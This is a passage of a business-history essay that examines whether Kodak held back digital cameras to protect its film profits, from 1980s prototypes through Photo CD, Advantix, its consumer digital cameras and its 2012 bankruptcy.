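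Videk, which built the sensor into an industrial camera called the Megaplus, had started as an employee venture. In 1984 Kodak began offering $25,000 in seed money to employees with promising ideas, and more than half of the resulting companies worked on digital technology. The Megaplus was one of the first digital cameras whose pictures were as sharp as film in a snapshot-sized print. It had a 15-pound power supply and could only be used on a bench.

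None of these customers was about to stop buying film for family snapshots. Some of the engineers who bought the SP-2000 might otherwise have used high-speed movie film, but at $110,000 per unit there can't have been many of them. Selling digital equipment only where little film was at stake is weak evidence that Kodak was protecting its film revenue, because the prices alone would have produced the same pattern. A factory that loses money whenever a machine jams may pay $11,500 for a camera, but a parent will not pay that to photograph a birthday. Sony, which had no film business to protect, also ended up selling to businesses.

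### The viewer and the missing camera

The television viewer that Kodak showed at Photokina is more revealing, because Kodak designed it for amateurs. It scanned a negative from the new disc camera, reversed the colours and put the picture on a television set. The owner could zoom in, correct the colour and crop the picture, then pass these choices on to the photofinisher who made the print. The viewer offered one of the Mavica's attractions, pictures on the family television, to people who still bought film and paid for processing.

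Moore considered this a weaker concept than Sony's, since the owner still had to send the film away and could not erase and reuse it. Yet the viewer contained the sensor that outperformed Sony's, so Kodak had put the better component for an electronic camera into an accessory for film. Two years later, while Sony and Canon were working on electronic cameras, Fuji, Kodak's main rival in film, demonstrated a similar system at Photokina and priced it in Japan at about $200.

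The viewer also had a technical argument in its favor. Film captured much more detail than any sensor, so an owner who scanned a negative still had a good original to print. A customer in 1982 could reasonably have preferred that to a Mavica. But a company that didn't sell film would have had less reason to look for ways to combine film with electronics. Film income probably influenced which electronic products Kodak developed for amateurs, even though Kodak was not holding back a finished camera.

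In 1985 the *Wall Street Journal* described Kodak's approach to consumer digital products as a mix of concern about cannibalization and uncertainty about where the technology was going. Vinokurova and Kapoor similarly write in their 2022 draft that managers wanted to postpone the change to digital in amateur photography and motion pictures, their most profitable markets, because they had no clear plan for making money from it. In the managers' worst-case scenario, digital cameras would earn only the thin margins of consumer electronics, which could not easily sustain a company built around film. Colour film and paper had historically supplied about three-quarters of Kodak's profits.

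The same worry about margins led Kodak to look outside photography. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, hoping to use its own knowledge of chemistry to develop medicines, which were less profitable than film but much more profitable than electronics. Protecting film did not require a drug company, so managers seem to have feared that film would eventually decline and that digital cameras might not replace its profits.

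Kodak set up a Consumer Electronics unit in 1984. Two years later it renamed the unit Electronic Photography and turned to commercial customers, much as Sony had done. In 1987 the unit offered the broadest still-video line of any manufacturer. The line included two machines for recording and playing pictures, a stand that turned prints and slides into video images, and a transceiver for sending pictures by telephone. The transceiver compressed each picture before sending it, using a method similar to the later JPEG standard. In 1989 CBS News used the transceiver to get pictures out of Tiananmen Square after the Chinese government blocked satellite transmission.

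The line did not include a camera. Kodak had developed one but never put it on sale, according to a note in Vinokurova and Kapoor's 2025 history. Customers could use the equipment with another company's electronic camera or with Kodak slides and prints.

This is a better example of a withheld product than Sasson's prototype, because such a camera was clearly feasible. Canon was already selling a still-video camera, Sony was launching one, and Kodak was selling the machines that went with them. The note gives no reason for the decision. Kodak may have thought that its own camera would take customers away from film, but it may equally have concluded that Canon and Sony already had a small market covered, or that a low-resolution camera would harm a brand known for sharp pictures. Kodak's managers judged electronic images against 35 mm film, whereas Sony came to still cameras from video, where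 standards were lower. These cameras failed commercially among amateurs, so Kodak did not give up much by staying out.

### The Sasson–Hills camera of 1989

The strongest claim that Kodak suppressed a working camera in the 1980s concerns one that Sasson built with his colleague Robert Hills in 1989. According to BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak*, it was a digital single-lens reflex camera, in which the photographer looks through the same lens that takes the picture. It had 1.2 megapixels, 120 times as many as the 1975 prototype, and stored compressed images on memory cards. An uncompressed picture would have taken 1.2 million bytes at eight bits per pixel, so compression determined how many pictures a card could hold. The cards replaced the tape recorder that Sasson had reluctantly put in his first camera.

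BGR considers the camera good enough to have sold. In the usual story, Kodak's marketing department turned it down because it would have reduced film sales. The evidence for this is Sasson's recollection that Kodak told him it could sell the camera but would not. Snopes, however, says this remark was about his early prototypes. The retellings neither name the person who refused nor quote a memo or minutes. Vinokurova and Kapoor, who interviewed Sasson, do not mention the camera in their 2025 history.

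Sasson heard Kodak's explanation firsthand and had no obvious reason to invent it, but he may not have seen how the decision was made. A marketing manager might tell an engineer "it would hurt film" while also having doubts about the price or the number of buyers.

The wider situation at Kodak makes his account plausible. In December 1989 the board chose Kay Whitmore over Phillip Samper as the next chief executive, and Whitmore promised to keep the company closer to its core businesses in film and photographic chemicals. The blog article on Barabba treats this as a choice of film over digital, because it credits Samper with a deep appreciation of digital technology. But at the time, the *New York Times* described the contest as one between a technical man with manufacturing experience and a marketing man. It also reported that analysts blamed the core businesses for most of Kodak's earnings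 problems, which would be reason enough to give them more attention.

A company without a film business might well have sold the 1989 camera. Canon and Sony had brought out cameras with less than a third of its resolution for $2,595 and $4,000, and newspapers would have welcomed a sharper picture. The camera still fell short of the two million pixels that Sasson had set as the standard for amateurs.

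The Sasson–Hills camera would probably have been too expensive for them as well. The Videk camera had a similar number of pixels and cost at least $11,500, even though it didn't have to be portable or run on batteries. At a similar price, the Sasson–Hills camera would have sold to professionals, but too few of them to noticeably affect film sales. Kodak apparently came to accept this, since it started selling a digital single-lens reflex to professionals in 1991, at $20,000 or more.

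So if marketing did refuse the 1989 camera to protect film, it was probably worried about more than lost film sales to the camera's first buyers. It may have feared that a Kodak digital camera would convince other photographers, and the shops that developed their film, that film was becoming obsolete. Or Sasson and Hills may have had a much cheaper camera in mind, which would have threatened film more directly and made the refusal harder to defend on technical grounds. Knowing the price they proposed would help to decide between these possibilities, but it does not appear in the published accounts.

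## Products that combined film and digital, 1990–1999

In September 1990, nine months after Kodak's board chose Kay Whitmore as the next chief executive, the company announced Photo CD, a digital system for amateurs who took pictures on film. It was the best known of Kodak's hybrid products, which captured pictures on film and stored, edited or displayed them digitally. Kodak also began selling all-digital cameras, to professionals in 1991 and through Apple in 1994. By the middle of the decade it was no longer keeping digital cameras off the market, so the question is why so much of its digital work still depended on film.

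### Photo CD

Photo CD grew out of the television viewer that Kodak had demonstrated in 1982. The customer shot a roll of 35 mm film and took it to a photofinisher, who developed it and scanned each negative for an extra charge. According to CreativePro's *Whatever Happened to Photo CD?*, the lab used a Kodak scanner, a Sun minicomputer and a CD writer. The customer took home a compact disc and viewed the pictures on a television connected to a disc player. Kodak developed the system with Philips, the Dutch electronics company. Kodak (1990) announced that the discs would also play on Philips's interactive CD machines and some computer drives. Sales began in 1992.

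As Arieli, in *The Laser Adventure*, explains, the disc held up to 100 pictures, each in five sizes.

| Size in pixels | Total pixels | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 192 | 25,000 | Thumbnails |
| 256 × 384 | 98,000 | Small pictures on a computer |
| 512 × 768 | 393,000 | Television |
| 1,024 × 1,536 | 1.6 million | High-definition television |
| 2,048 × 3,072 | 6.3 million | Prints up to about 20 by 30 cm |

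At three bytes per pixel, the largest size took up 18 megabytes, and 100 such pictures would have needed nearly three discs. Kodak's format therefore stored the television-sized picture in full and the larger ones only as corrections. To rebuild the next size up, software enlarged the smaller picture by interpolation, as Sasson's playback unit had done. It then added the stored differences between this estimate and the actual scan. Most of the differences were small, so they compressed well, and a picture shrank to about 5.5 megabytes. (Vinokurova and Kapoor give the resolution as 18 megapixels, probably because of a confusion with the 18 megabytes.)

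Physics Today's *Photography and HDTV* (1991) reported that the discs would hold 16 times as much detail as a television could show, which is the ratio between the largest size in the table and the television size. The extra detail was useful only for zooming in or making prints, because a television showing the whole picture could not display it.

Photo CD depended on film, so it did not take sales away from it. To fill a disc, a customer had to buy and develop about four rolls of 24 exposures before paying for the scans. Kodak expected the system to become a $600 million business by 1997, with operating earnings of $100 million, on top of what it earned from the film.

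### Better value, or a way to delay

Vinokurova and Kapoor write that Kodak's managers believed hybrid products gave customers more for their money than electronic cameras did. The managers were right in 1992, when Physics Today reported that scanning the first 24 pictures cost about $20, or 83 cents each. For that price plus the cost of film and developing, the owner of a $50 camera got digital pictures of 6.3 million pixels. Kodak's own digital camera for professionals recorded about a fifth as many pixels and cost at least $20,000, enough to have 1,000 rolls of film scanned.

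Philips had no film business to protect, yet it helped develop Photo CD, which it saw as an extension of its interactive CD system, according to Tekkiepix's *Photo CD*. This is some independent evidence that a company could have a reason to sell a hybrid product other than protecting film. But Philips wanted to sell disc players, and would presumably have been just as happy with discs of pictures from digital cameras.

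The less favourable reading is that Kodak used hybrids to postpone the switch to digital. Tekkiepix describes Photo CD as a response to the threat from electronic cameras, and Vinokurova and Kapoor write that Kodak wanted to make its competitors' low-resolution cameras unacceptable to buyers. This was ordinary competition on picture quality, where Kodak was strongest, and customers got better pictures as a result.

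The two readings differ more in their predictions for later years. In the earlier example, a digital product would earn 60 a year and destroy 80 of film profit. If a hybrid earned only 10 but left film sales unchanged, a film company with no rival would gain 10 from the hybrid and lose 20 from the digital product. It would prefer the hybrid until the digital product could earn more than 90. A company without film would switch much sooner. The customer-value argument weakens as sensors improve and get cheaper, but the film company's reason for preferring hybrids can last years longer. Film income is therefore a more plausible explanation for a hybrid launched late in the decade than for Photo CD.

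Photo CD did little to reassure journalists about the future of film, if that was Kodak's hope. In *Can You Picture This?*, an article in *Time*, Elmer-DeWitt (1992) presented it as a first glimpse of a revolution in photography. The next year, a writer in *Forbes* saw it as a sure sign that computers would eventually absorb film photography too.

Photo CD did not become popular with amateurs. Few home computers had a CD drive, and still pictures flickered on an ordinary television. Kodak had told photofinishers that scanning would cost them about $1 a picture, so that they could charge $3, but their costs never fell that low. Kodak's managers had doubted in 1976 that people wanted to look at photographs on a television set, and most of the company's customers still did not want to in 1992.

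Professionals were more interested, because Photo CD was a cheap source of good scans. Henshall, in *Wither Photo CD?*, calls the professional version an afterthought but reports that the system caught on in desktop publishing. In 1998 Kodak tried again with amateurs, announcing Picture CD with Intel. The two companies planned to spend up to $150 million on joint marketing over three years.

According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, the imaging kiosk was the only hybrid that made a profit. Customers used it in shops to edit and print their pictures. Kodak introduced it in Australia in late 1993 and in the United States in 1997, and had installed more than 7,000 by the end of that year. Unlike Photo CD, the kiosk required no new equipment at home, and it produced prints, which people already wanted.

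### Cineon

Kodak took a similar approach in cinema. Cineon, which it first supplied to its own Cinesite studio in Hollywood in 1992, consisted of a scanner, a workstation and a film recorder. The scanner used a CCD to measure how much red, green and blue light passed through each point of the negative. It stored each measurement as a 10-bit number, which allows 1,024 levels, compared with 256 in an ordinary 8-bit image. The scale was logarithmic, so equal steps represented equal ratios of light. This suits film, whose density photographers also measure on a logarithmic scale, and preserves detail in both shadows and highlights.

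Artists at the workstation could remove scratches, combine shots or correct colours. A laser then recorded the finished frames onto new film. In 1993 Cinesite used the system to restore Disney's *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*, the first film to be scanned in full, repaired digitally and recorded back onto film.

A studio using Cineon thus bought film for the camera, the recorder, and the prints it sent to theatres. Vinokurova and Kapoor write that Kodak developed Cineon in response to Sony's aggressive marketing of electronic video to film-makers, and that the system prolonged sales of both camera film and print film.

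Kodak had a further reason to keep the studios as customers, because losing them would have raised the cost of supplying film for family snapshots. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, explains in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that the company coated film on rolls 60 inches wide moving at 300 feet a minute, and that its costs per roll rose steeply when production fell. He recalls that theatrical prints absorbed a huge share of the factory's overhead.

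The motive to protect film was therefore at least as strong in cinema as in amateur photography, but it is hard to name anything that Kodak held back. Theatres still projected film, so even a movie made entirely on computers needed film prints. Philips had no film to sell, but it later licensed part of Kodak's scanning technology for its own film scanner, which suggests that it also saw a market for this kind of equipment. Kodak had stopped selling the Cineon workstation software by 1997. This suggests that it did not consider the product essential to the survival of cinema film, although by then others could use its file format.

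### Advantix

In 1996 Kodak launched Advantix, its brand of a new film format, the Advanced Photo System. The film had a magnetic layer where the camera could record information about each picture, such as the date. Vinokurova and Kapoor list date stamps and a preview on a small LCD screen as its attractions. Kodak had interviewed more than 22,000 consumers in eleven countries, and its annual report for 1995 described the system as the most impressive achievement since colour film. An Advantix camera cost $195 when an Olympus 35 mm compact cost $82. Vinokurova and Kapoor could not find out how many Kodak sold.

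Critics argue that Kodak built the system around film when it should have been moving away from film. The preview screen supports their argument, because to display a picture before the film was developed, the camera also had to capture it with an electronic sensor. The owner already had a digital picture but still had to pay for film and processing to keep it.

In Kodak's defence, most families were still better off with film in 1997. Printing requires a better picture than a tiny screen does. Kodak was promoting its DC210 that year as the leading megapixel digital camera under $1,000. For that money, a buyer could get several Advantix film cameras and did not need a computer to use them.

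This is a good argument for selling film cameras in 1996, but a weaker one for inventing a new kind of film. Advantix film did not fit the cameras people owned, and photofinishers needed suitable equipment to process it, so the format would need years of sales to pay off. If the managers still believed Kodak's 1978 forecast that digital would replace film in the 2000s, they would have expected the new format to last perhaps ten years. Kodak made Advantix cameras until 2004.

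Only a company that earned its money from film had a strong reason to take that risk. Advantix is therefore better evidence than Photo CD that Kodak was protecting its film revenue, although it did so by releasing a new product rather than withholding one. Any harm came from committing money and engineers that Kodak could have used elsewhere.

### Digital cameras for professionals and for Apple

Kodak sold digital cameras during the same period as its hybrid products. Its first digital camera for professional photographers, the DCS of 1991, combined the body of a Nikon F3 film camera with Kodak electronics and the first colour sensor with more than a million pixels. Kodak advertised it as a way to convert to digital without changing cameras. The DCS series eventually had six models, priced between $20,000 and $25,000, and sold 974 units from 1991 to 1994.

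At those prices, the DCS series brought in between $19 million and $25 million over four years, while Kodak's total revenue in 1993 alone was $12.6 billion. Many of the buyers must have used less film afterwards, but Kodak sold to them anyway. If Kodak refused the Sasson–Hills camera in 1989 to protect film sales, it dropped that objection about two years later. But the DCS had so few buyers that it put very little film income at risk.

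The Apple QuickTake 100 is a better test, because it was a camera for ordinary computer users. In June 1992 Kodak set up a Computer Camera Products group to design and make cameras for other companies to sell. The group's first product was the QuickTake, which came out in 1994 with a sensor based on the one in the second DCS model. Apple sold 80,000 in the first year, eight times as many digital cameras as all manufacturers combined had sold before.

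Sasson was referring to this camera when he remarked on Kodak's fear of cannibalizing film. Vinokurova and Kapoor instead describe the arrangement as a new kind of partnership, which let Kodak benefit from improvements in personal computers. Apple could reach computer owners more easily than Kodak could.

Selling the camera under Apple's name would have been a strange way to protect film sales, because a QuickTake used no film whatever its brand. At most, the arrangement let Kodak avoid telling drugstores and photofinishers that it was now offering amateurs a replacement for film. Sasson may have meant this, and it would fit Kodak's long silence about his 1975 prototype. But Kodak soon sold consumer digital cameras under its own name too, so any such caution did not last.

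### Fisher's strategy and the search for a buyer

In December 1993 George Fisher, the head of Motorola, replaced Whitmore and became the first outsider to run Kodak. *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Fisher (Pageau, 2026), reports that Kodak had just lost about $1.5 billion in a year and owed $9.5 billion. Fisher later said that Kodak had three great businesses, in photography, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, but that only film was generating significant cash, and not enough to fund all three.

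Kodak had already arranged to spin off its chemical business. In 1994 Fisher sold the drug companies and other businesses outside imaging for $7.9 billion and used most of the money to reduce debt. In March of that year he put the company's digital work into a separate Digital and Applied Imaging group. In its announcement, Kodak said that traditional products would supply most of its earnings "for a long time", but that digital imaging was growing faster and the company had to succeed at selling its own electronic technology.

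A separate division can reduce the replacement effect inside a company because its managers are responsible for digital sales and lose nothing personally when a customer stops buying film. But senior executives, who also have to consider the film business, still decide the division's budget and which products it handles.

The digital business was also losing a lot of money. Ty Govatos estimated the losses at $200 to $400 million a year in July 1992, well before Fisher arrived, so they were not a result of Fisher's strategy. Govatos placed most of them in Kodak's Information sector, which also contained the struggling copier business, and an outsider would have had trouble separating the digital losses from the copier losses. Still, the DCS was bringing in about $5 or $6 million a year, which could not have covered much of the cost of developing electronic photography. Kodak's digital photography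 business never broke even in the 1990s.

These losses are evidence against the idea that Kodak only wanted to protect its film profits, since such a company would not have spent so much of them on digital technology. Film income paid for research that a smaller electronics company might have had to abandon. However, the estimate doesn't show how much went into cameras and how much into products such as Photo CD, which supported film.

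Fisher later told Vinokurova and Kapoor that Kodak had expected digital photography to come fast, "and when it did not, we had to come up with an interim ..." By his account, Kodak invested in digital cameras too early and turned to hybrids because there was not yet enough demand. This doesn't quite match the order of events, since Kodak announced Photo CD three years before Fisher joined. His account fits the later 1990s better, when Kodak was selling digital cameras, kiosks, Advantix and Picture CD at the same time.

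In the mid-1990s Fisher and his chief financial officer, Harry Kavetas, also tried to find a buyer for the whole company. Vinokurova and Kapoor learned of this from the executives involved, some of whom had kept notes. Fisher and Kavetas held merger talks with companies including Xerox, Intel, Adobe, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, but found no buyer. They also considered buying Apple, which was then in serious trouble, but expected the two companies' cultures to clash.

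Executives who were offering to sell Kodak to Intel can't have been determined to keep it a film company. They seem to have concluded that its best chance was an owner with other sources of profit. None of these companies bought Kodak, perhaps because they also saw little money in digital photography. They may equally have thought the price too high or not wanted a film business with a doubtful future.

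### Shih and Waybright

Two people who worked on Kodak's digital products have disagreed publicly about how far the company held them back. Shih, one of the two, writes that the criticism of Kodak for compromising its digital efforts to protect film is "overblown". He says senior managers knew digital would replace film and tracked how fast it was happening. By his account, his division had no obligation to the old factories or methods, and it built a leading position in digital cameras.

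Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly in digital imaging, replied to Shih in a comment on the online version of his article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*. He pointed out that Shih had arrived only in 1997, and argued that Kodak had squandered a possible lead in digital imaging, and perhaps in social media, in the years before then because its leaders lacked the vision to see what was clear to the engineers.

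Waybright's example was Image Magic, a system on which he was chief engineer in 1990. It made "fantasy" photographs of visitors to the Epcot theme park in Florida. Its remote printing centre, at the delivery company Airborne Express in Wilmington, Ohio, could get prints to anyone in the continental United States the next day. By 1993, he wrote, it was easy to foresee that better and cheaper digital images and faster data connections would let such a service thrive. A couple of his programmers could have written software to open the printing centre to people with Apple computers, and Kodak could later have added picture sharing and photo effects. But he said Kodak's strategy was "growing digital only where it was not potentially parasitic to film."

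Shih and Waybright contradict each other less than they seem to, because Shih's evidence comes from 1997 to 2003 and Waybright's from the early 1990s. Shih told another reader that his time at Kodak was "a limited slice of history". He answered six commenters, but not Waybright. Each man also has an interest in his version, since Shih is defending the division he ran and Waybright is describing an opportunity that he believes he saw and his employer missed.

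Other commenters are similarly divided. Craig McGowan, a product manager in Shih's division, saw no lack of commitment to digital. Jeffrey Hardy, a consultant to Kodak's motion picture business in the early 1990s, wrote a study warning that digital technology was coming fast, and says that the people around the vice president he worked for rejected it without consideration. His account suggests that Shih's description of senior management did not apply to everyone below them. It doesn't quite describe managers protecting revenue, since managers who don't believe a threat is coming have no reason to delay it.

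Waybright's rule can't have been absolute even in his own time. Kodak started selling the DCS in 1991 and set up the group that made the QuickTake in 1992, and both cameras replaced film for the people who used them. But without such a rule, it is hard to explain why Kodak didn't build the printing service. The printing centre already existed, the first step required only a few programmers, and Kodak had funded employee ventures in the 1980s. Few people had digital pictures to send in 1993, so demand would have been small at first, but that was a reason to start small. The main weakness of this explanation is its evidence, since Waybright was writing more than twenty years later, names no document, and does not say that he formally proposed the service and had it turned down.

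Shih's own replies to readers partly support Waybright. Kodak's film side bought a start-up called PictureVision and gave it the exclusive rights to online photo printing. Shih writes that this conflicted with what the digital unit was trying to do. The film managers expected people to have their digital pictures printed on traditional photographic paper, which was part of Kodak's core business. So Kodak eventually entered the business Waybright had in mind, but it put the film side in charge. Shih's division may have had the freedom to make cameras but no authority over what people did with the pictures.

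Revenue protection explains Kodak's decisions about printing and film formats in the 1990s better than its decisions about cameras. The preemption argument is one explanation for the difference. Canon and Sony were already selling electronic cameras, and Apple could have found another manufacturer, so a rival launch was almost certain and Kodak could save little film income by staying out. Online printing still had no established competitors in 1993, and few other companies could make colour film, so Kodak could reasonably believe that it could choose when to launch new products in those businesses.

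## Kodak sells digital cameras in volume and goes bankrupt, 2000–2012

By 2002, when digital cameras first outsold film cameras, Kodak's EasyShare line for families had five models, priced from about $200 to $400. Vinokurova and Kapoor quote a report from that year crediting the line's success to easier downloading and longer battery life. For professionals, Kodak introduced a 14-megapixel camera at $4,995, a quarter of the price of its first DCS, as Canon was preparing a 12-megapixel model at $9,000.

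Kodak led the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005. Kodak (2007), citing a market research firm, reported that it also sold the most digital cameras in the United States in 2006 and was among the top three sellers worldwide. Digital cameras were hurting film, and Kodak was now selling them successfully, but it made almost no money from them.

### Film profits and digital losses

Securities analysts expected Kodak's digital photography business to break even in 2002, then pushed the date back. Vinokurova and Kapoor say it broke even in 2003, citing a conference call with investors that October. Kodak's later accounts show its consumer digital segment losing money in both 2004 and 2005, so either the break-even did not last or it covered a different set of products.

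The figures below come from the 2006 and 2010 annual reports, each of which covers three years. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and earnings are before interest, tax and restructuring costs.

| Year | Film sales | Film earnings | Film margin | Digital sales | Digital earnings | Digital margin | One-off patent income in digital earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7,051 | 854 | 12.1% | 2,366 | −189 | −8.0% | – |
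| 2005 | 5,325 | 540 | 10.1% | 3,215 | −131 | −4.1% | about 58 |
| 2006 | 4,156 | 358 | 8.6% | 2,920 | 1 | 0.0% | about 190 |
| 2008 | 2,987 | 196 | 6.6% | 3,088 | −177 | −5.7% | 227 |
| 2009 | 2,257 | 159 | 7.0% | 2,619 | 35 | 1.3% | 435 |
| 2010 | 1,767 | 64 | 3.6% | 2,739 | 331 | 12.1% | 838 |

Between 2004 and 2006 the film segment's yearly earnings fell by $496 million. To replace them at a steady 5% profit on sales, Kodak would have needed another $9.9 billion of digital sales a year, over three times what the digital segment sold in 2006. Without patent income, digital products earned less than 5% in each of these years. The segment made a tiny profit in 2006, but without one-off patent licences it would have lost about $189 million, as much as in 2004.

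The comparison is rough, partly because Kodak changed its segments somewhat between the two reports. "Film" here also includes paper, film cameras and photofinishing, so film itself may have had a higher margin. The digital segment included kiosks and, by 2008, inkjet printers, which were still losing money.

Excluding restructuring costs also makes film look more profitable. The film segment earned $1.75 billion from 2004 to 2006, while restructuring cost the whole company $2.8 billion. Not all of that was for film, but closing film factories and processing laboratories was a large part of what Kodak was doing in those years.

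### Why digital cameras earned so little

In MIT Sloan Management Review, Shih explains the thin margins on digital cameras by comparing how companies made them with how they made film. Making colour film meant coating a fast-moving plastic base with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, each of a precise thickness, in complete darkness. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to challenge Kodak seriously, so Kodak could keep its prices well above its costs.

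Digital cameras used general-purpose semiconductor technology. Chip makers were already improving their methods and cutting costs by producing huge numbers of processors and communications chips, and Kodak's experience with film did not help it compete with them. The chip makers sold components to anyone, so a good engineer could build a camera without knowing how to make its parts.

New companies could therefore enter cheaply, and by the end of 1998 more than 70 had done so, with over 250 models. Vinokurova and Kapoor add that a newcomer did not need a factory, because it could license the key technologies and hire a contract manufacturer. With so many similar cameras on sale, buyers could choose on price, which pushed prices down towards cost, a process economists call commoditization.

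Kodak's inventions did not protect it when digital cameras became easy to assemble. It had developed the colour filter array, the pattern of tiny filters used in virtually every colour image sensor, but competitors' cameras had it too. Even electronics companies suffered from the same change. Sony's Trinitron had been a leading television until flat panels and standard chips let other firms build good sets.

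Shih was defending his own division, but Kodak's accounts fit his explanation. In 2006, when Kodak led the American market, its sales of digital cameras and related products fell 17% because it sold fewer of them and prices dropped. WhatTheyThink reported that in 2011 Kodak was deliberately selling fewer digital cameras to improve its profits.

Vinokurova and Kapoor think price competition made it hard for any company to stay profitable. The best test of this view would be the earnings of the camera divisions at Canon and Sony, which sold more cameras worldwide than Kodak, because Kodak's accounts don't show whether its rivals did better. If those divisions earned a reasonable return, part of the problem was Kodak's own costs or products.

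### Why film was hard to shrink

If digital cameras could not replace film's profits, Kodak's alternative was a smaller film business, but this was hard to sustain because film factories have high fixed costs. Suppose a factory costs $500 million a year to run, plus $1 for each roll it makes. Each roll then costs $2 if the factory makes 500 million a year, but $6 if it makes 100 million. Raising the price to cover the higher cost would drive more customers to digital cameras and reduce volume again, which Shih calls a death spiral.

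Kodak also made film in large batches, and setting up even a short run used time and material. Because film has a limited shelf life, Kodak could not stockpile many years' supply of a slow-selling type. Shih remembers a year's sales of one film falling below a single production batch. Kodak could shorten the run and pay more in setup costs for each roll, or move production to a smaller line, which meant investing in a disappearing product. If it dropped the film, many of the photographers who used it, especially professionals, would switch to digital, leaving fewer sales to cover the factory's costs.

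Sales of film for theatrical prints, which covered much of the overhead, lasted longer. Kodak still described the market for motion picture film as stable in its report for 2006, when its sales to the film industry fell by only 2%. Once theatres moved to digital projection, Kodak could not cut costs fast enough.

Kodak did make other cuts quickly, and in 2006 it reduced the film segment's selling and administrative costs by a third and its research spending by more than half. The segment's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, still fell from 30.6% to 25.7%. Kodak attributed most of the drop to the price of silver and to faster depreciation, and less than one percentage point directly to lower volume. But the faster depreciation was also partly a result of the film business shrinking. Kodak was spreading the cost of its equipment over fewer years, presumably because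 it expected to stop using the equipment sooner.

Shops gave Kodak another reason to move carefully. Customers came in once to buy film, again to drop it off and a third time to collect the prints, and they often bought other things too. As film sales fell, shops had less reason to give Kodak shelf space. Shih says managers avoided discussing film's decline in public for many years in case they sped it up. The same caution may help to explain Kodak's long silence about Sasson's camera.

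### What the patents earned

Kodak made much more from licensing its digital inventions than from its own cameras. When it filed for bankruptcy, Kodak (2012) said its digital capture patents had earned more than $3 billion in licensing income since 2003. According to Practising Law Institute's *Take a Picture, It’ll Last Longer*, over 30 companies had licensed the patents, including Samsung, Nokia and Motorola.

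Kodak received its largest patent licensing payments near the end of this period. In 2009 it settled a patent dispute with LG and recorded $414 million in licensing revenue. A single deal in early 2010 brought in $550 million. Kodak reported that one-off licences totalled $1.5 billion from 2008 to 2010. Without them, the digital segment would have lost between $400 million and about $510 million in each of those years instead of appearing to recover.

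Very little of this money can have come from the patent on the 1975 camera. U.S. patents from that period lasted 17 years from the grant or 20 from the application, whichever was longer, so Lloyd and Sasson's had expired by 1997. Kodak earned the money mainly from the digital research it continued to fund after shelving their prototype.

It is hard to say how good a return this was. If Ty Govatos was right that electronic photography lost $200 to $400 million a year for ten years, those losses alone came to $2 to $4 billion by 1992. The licences brought in a similar amount, but 10 to 25 years later, when a dollar was worth less, and that income also had to cover research Kodak did after 1992. The research therefore had considerable value, but Kodak probably did not earn an attractive return on it from licensing alone.

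Kodak hoped to sell about 1,100 digital imaging patents for $2 billion. They eventually sold for about $525 million, according to Film and Digital Times. That price is a poor measure of the inventions' value because Kodak badly needed the money. Kodak complained that Apple, HTC and Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, had delayed licensing talks as Kodak's finances got worse. A company that owes royalties has good reason to wait if it expects the patent owner to run short of cash.

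### Inkjet printers and smartphones

Kodak's managers wanted another consumable with film's high margins, and printer ink looked like the best candidate. In 2000, analysts at Lehman Brothers told investors that ink cartridges were among the few products with margins that rivalled film's. The analysts expected people to print many of their digital pictures at home.

Kodak had also been early to inkjet printing. It bought an inkjet business in 1983, introduced the first portable inkjet printer a year later, sold the business in 1993 and bought it back in 2004. Antonio Perez, who became chief executive in 2005, had previously run Hewlett-Packard's inkjet division.

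In February 2007, Kodak launched consumer printers that reversed the razor-and-blade model. They cost about $50 more than competing printers, partly because they had a permanent print head, but their ink cost half as much. A customer who would have spent more than $100 on another company's ink saved money overall. Kodak hoped to attract people who printed about twice as much as the typical printer owner. Financial analysts doubted that enough people would pay more upfront to save later, or that Kodak could succeed with a niche product in a business that needed scale.

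Halving ink prices would have reduced the profit Hewlett-Packard, Canon and Epson made from their existing customers. Kodak was a newcomer with very little ink income to lose, so it had a reason to cut prices. This is the replacement effect again, with Kodak now as the entrant. Kodak (2011) reported that its consumer inkjet revenue rose 44% in the third quarter of that year. But Kodak had to spend heavily on building the business before enough printer owners were buying ink, and it lacked the money and scale to survive selling at low prices. It stopped selling the printers after it went bankrupt.

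Apple released the iPhone in 2007, a few months after Kodak's printers came out. As phone cameras and screens improved, most people no longer needed a separate camera, and they could show or send a picture without printing it. Smartphones reduced demand for Kodak's digital cameras and for the prints that were supposed to make up for the cameras' low margins.

Smartphones were only one cause of falling sales. Kodak attributed the 15% drop in its consumer digital revenue in 2009 mainly to the recession, and the segment had lost money before the iPhone existed. Phones made it much less likely that Kodak could hold out until digital photography became profitable.

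### The bankruptcy of January 2012

Kodak's sales fell 31% in the first quarter of 2011, when it had no deal comparable to the $550 million one of the previous year. Kodak (2011) reported that its digital revenue rose 2% excluding that deal. By the end of September it had $862 million in cash. It was paying both to expand its inkjet business and to close film operations, and Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the bankruptcy to the resulting cash shortage.

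On 19 January 2012 Kodak and its American subsidiaries filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. Citigroup provided a $950 million credit facility. Since 2003 Kodak had closed 13 factories and 130 processing laboratories and cut 47,000 jobs. By the time it filed, Kodak was mostly a digital company, with about 75% of its 2011 revenue coming from digital businesses that included a large commercial printing operation as well as consumer products.

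Kodak left bankruptcy in 2013 as a much smaller company selling products such as commercial printing systems, and its British pension plan took over the consumer film business. In 2020 Kodak returned to pharmaceuticals with a new division to make ingredients for generic drugs.

### What an earlier launch could have gained

If Kodak had started selling digital cameras to families around 1990, even a dominant share would have brought in little money for most of the decade, because the mass market was still nearly ten years away. Kodak would then have faced the same many competitors. It later reached first place in the United States without that early start, and lost money there. In the terms of the worked example, G was close to zero or negative, so even a company with no film business might have gained nothing from going first.

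Kodak would not necessarily have earned more from patents, either. If it had made its main inventions sooner, more of the patents would have expired before the mass market arrived, as the patent on Sasson's camera did.

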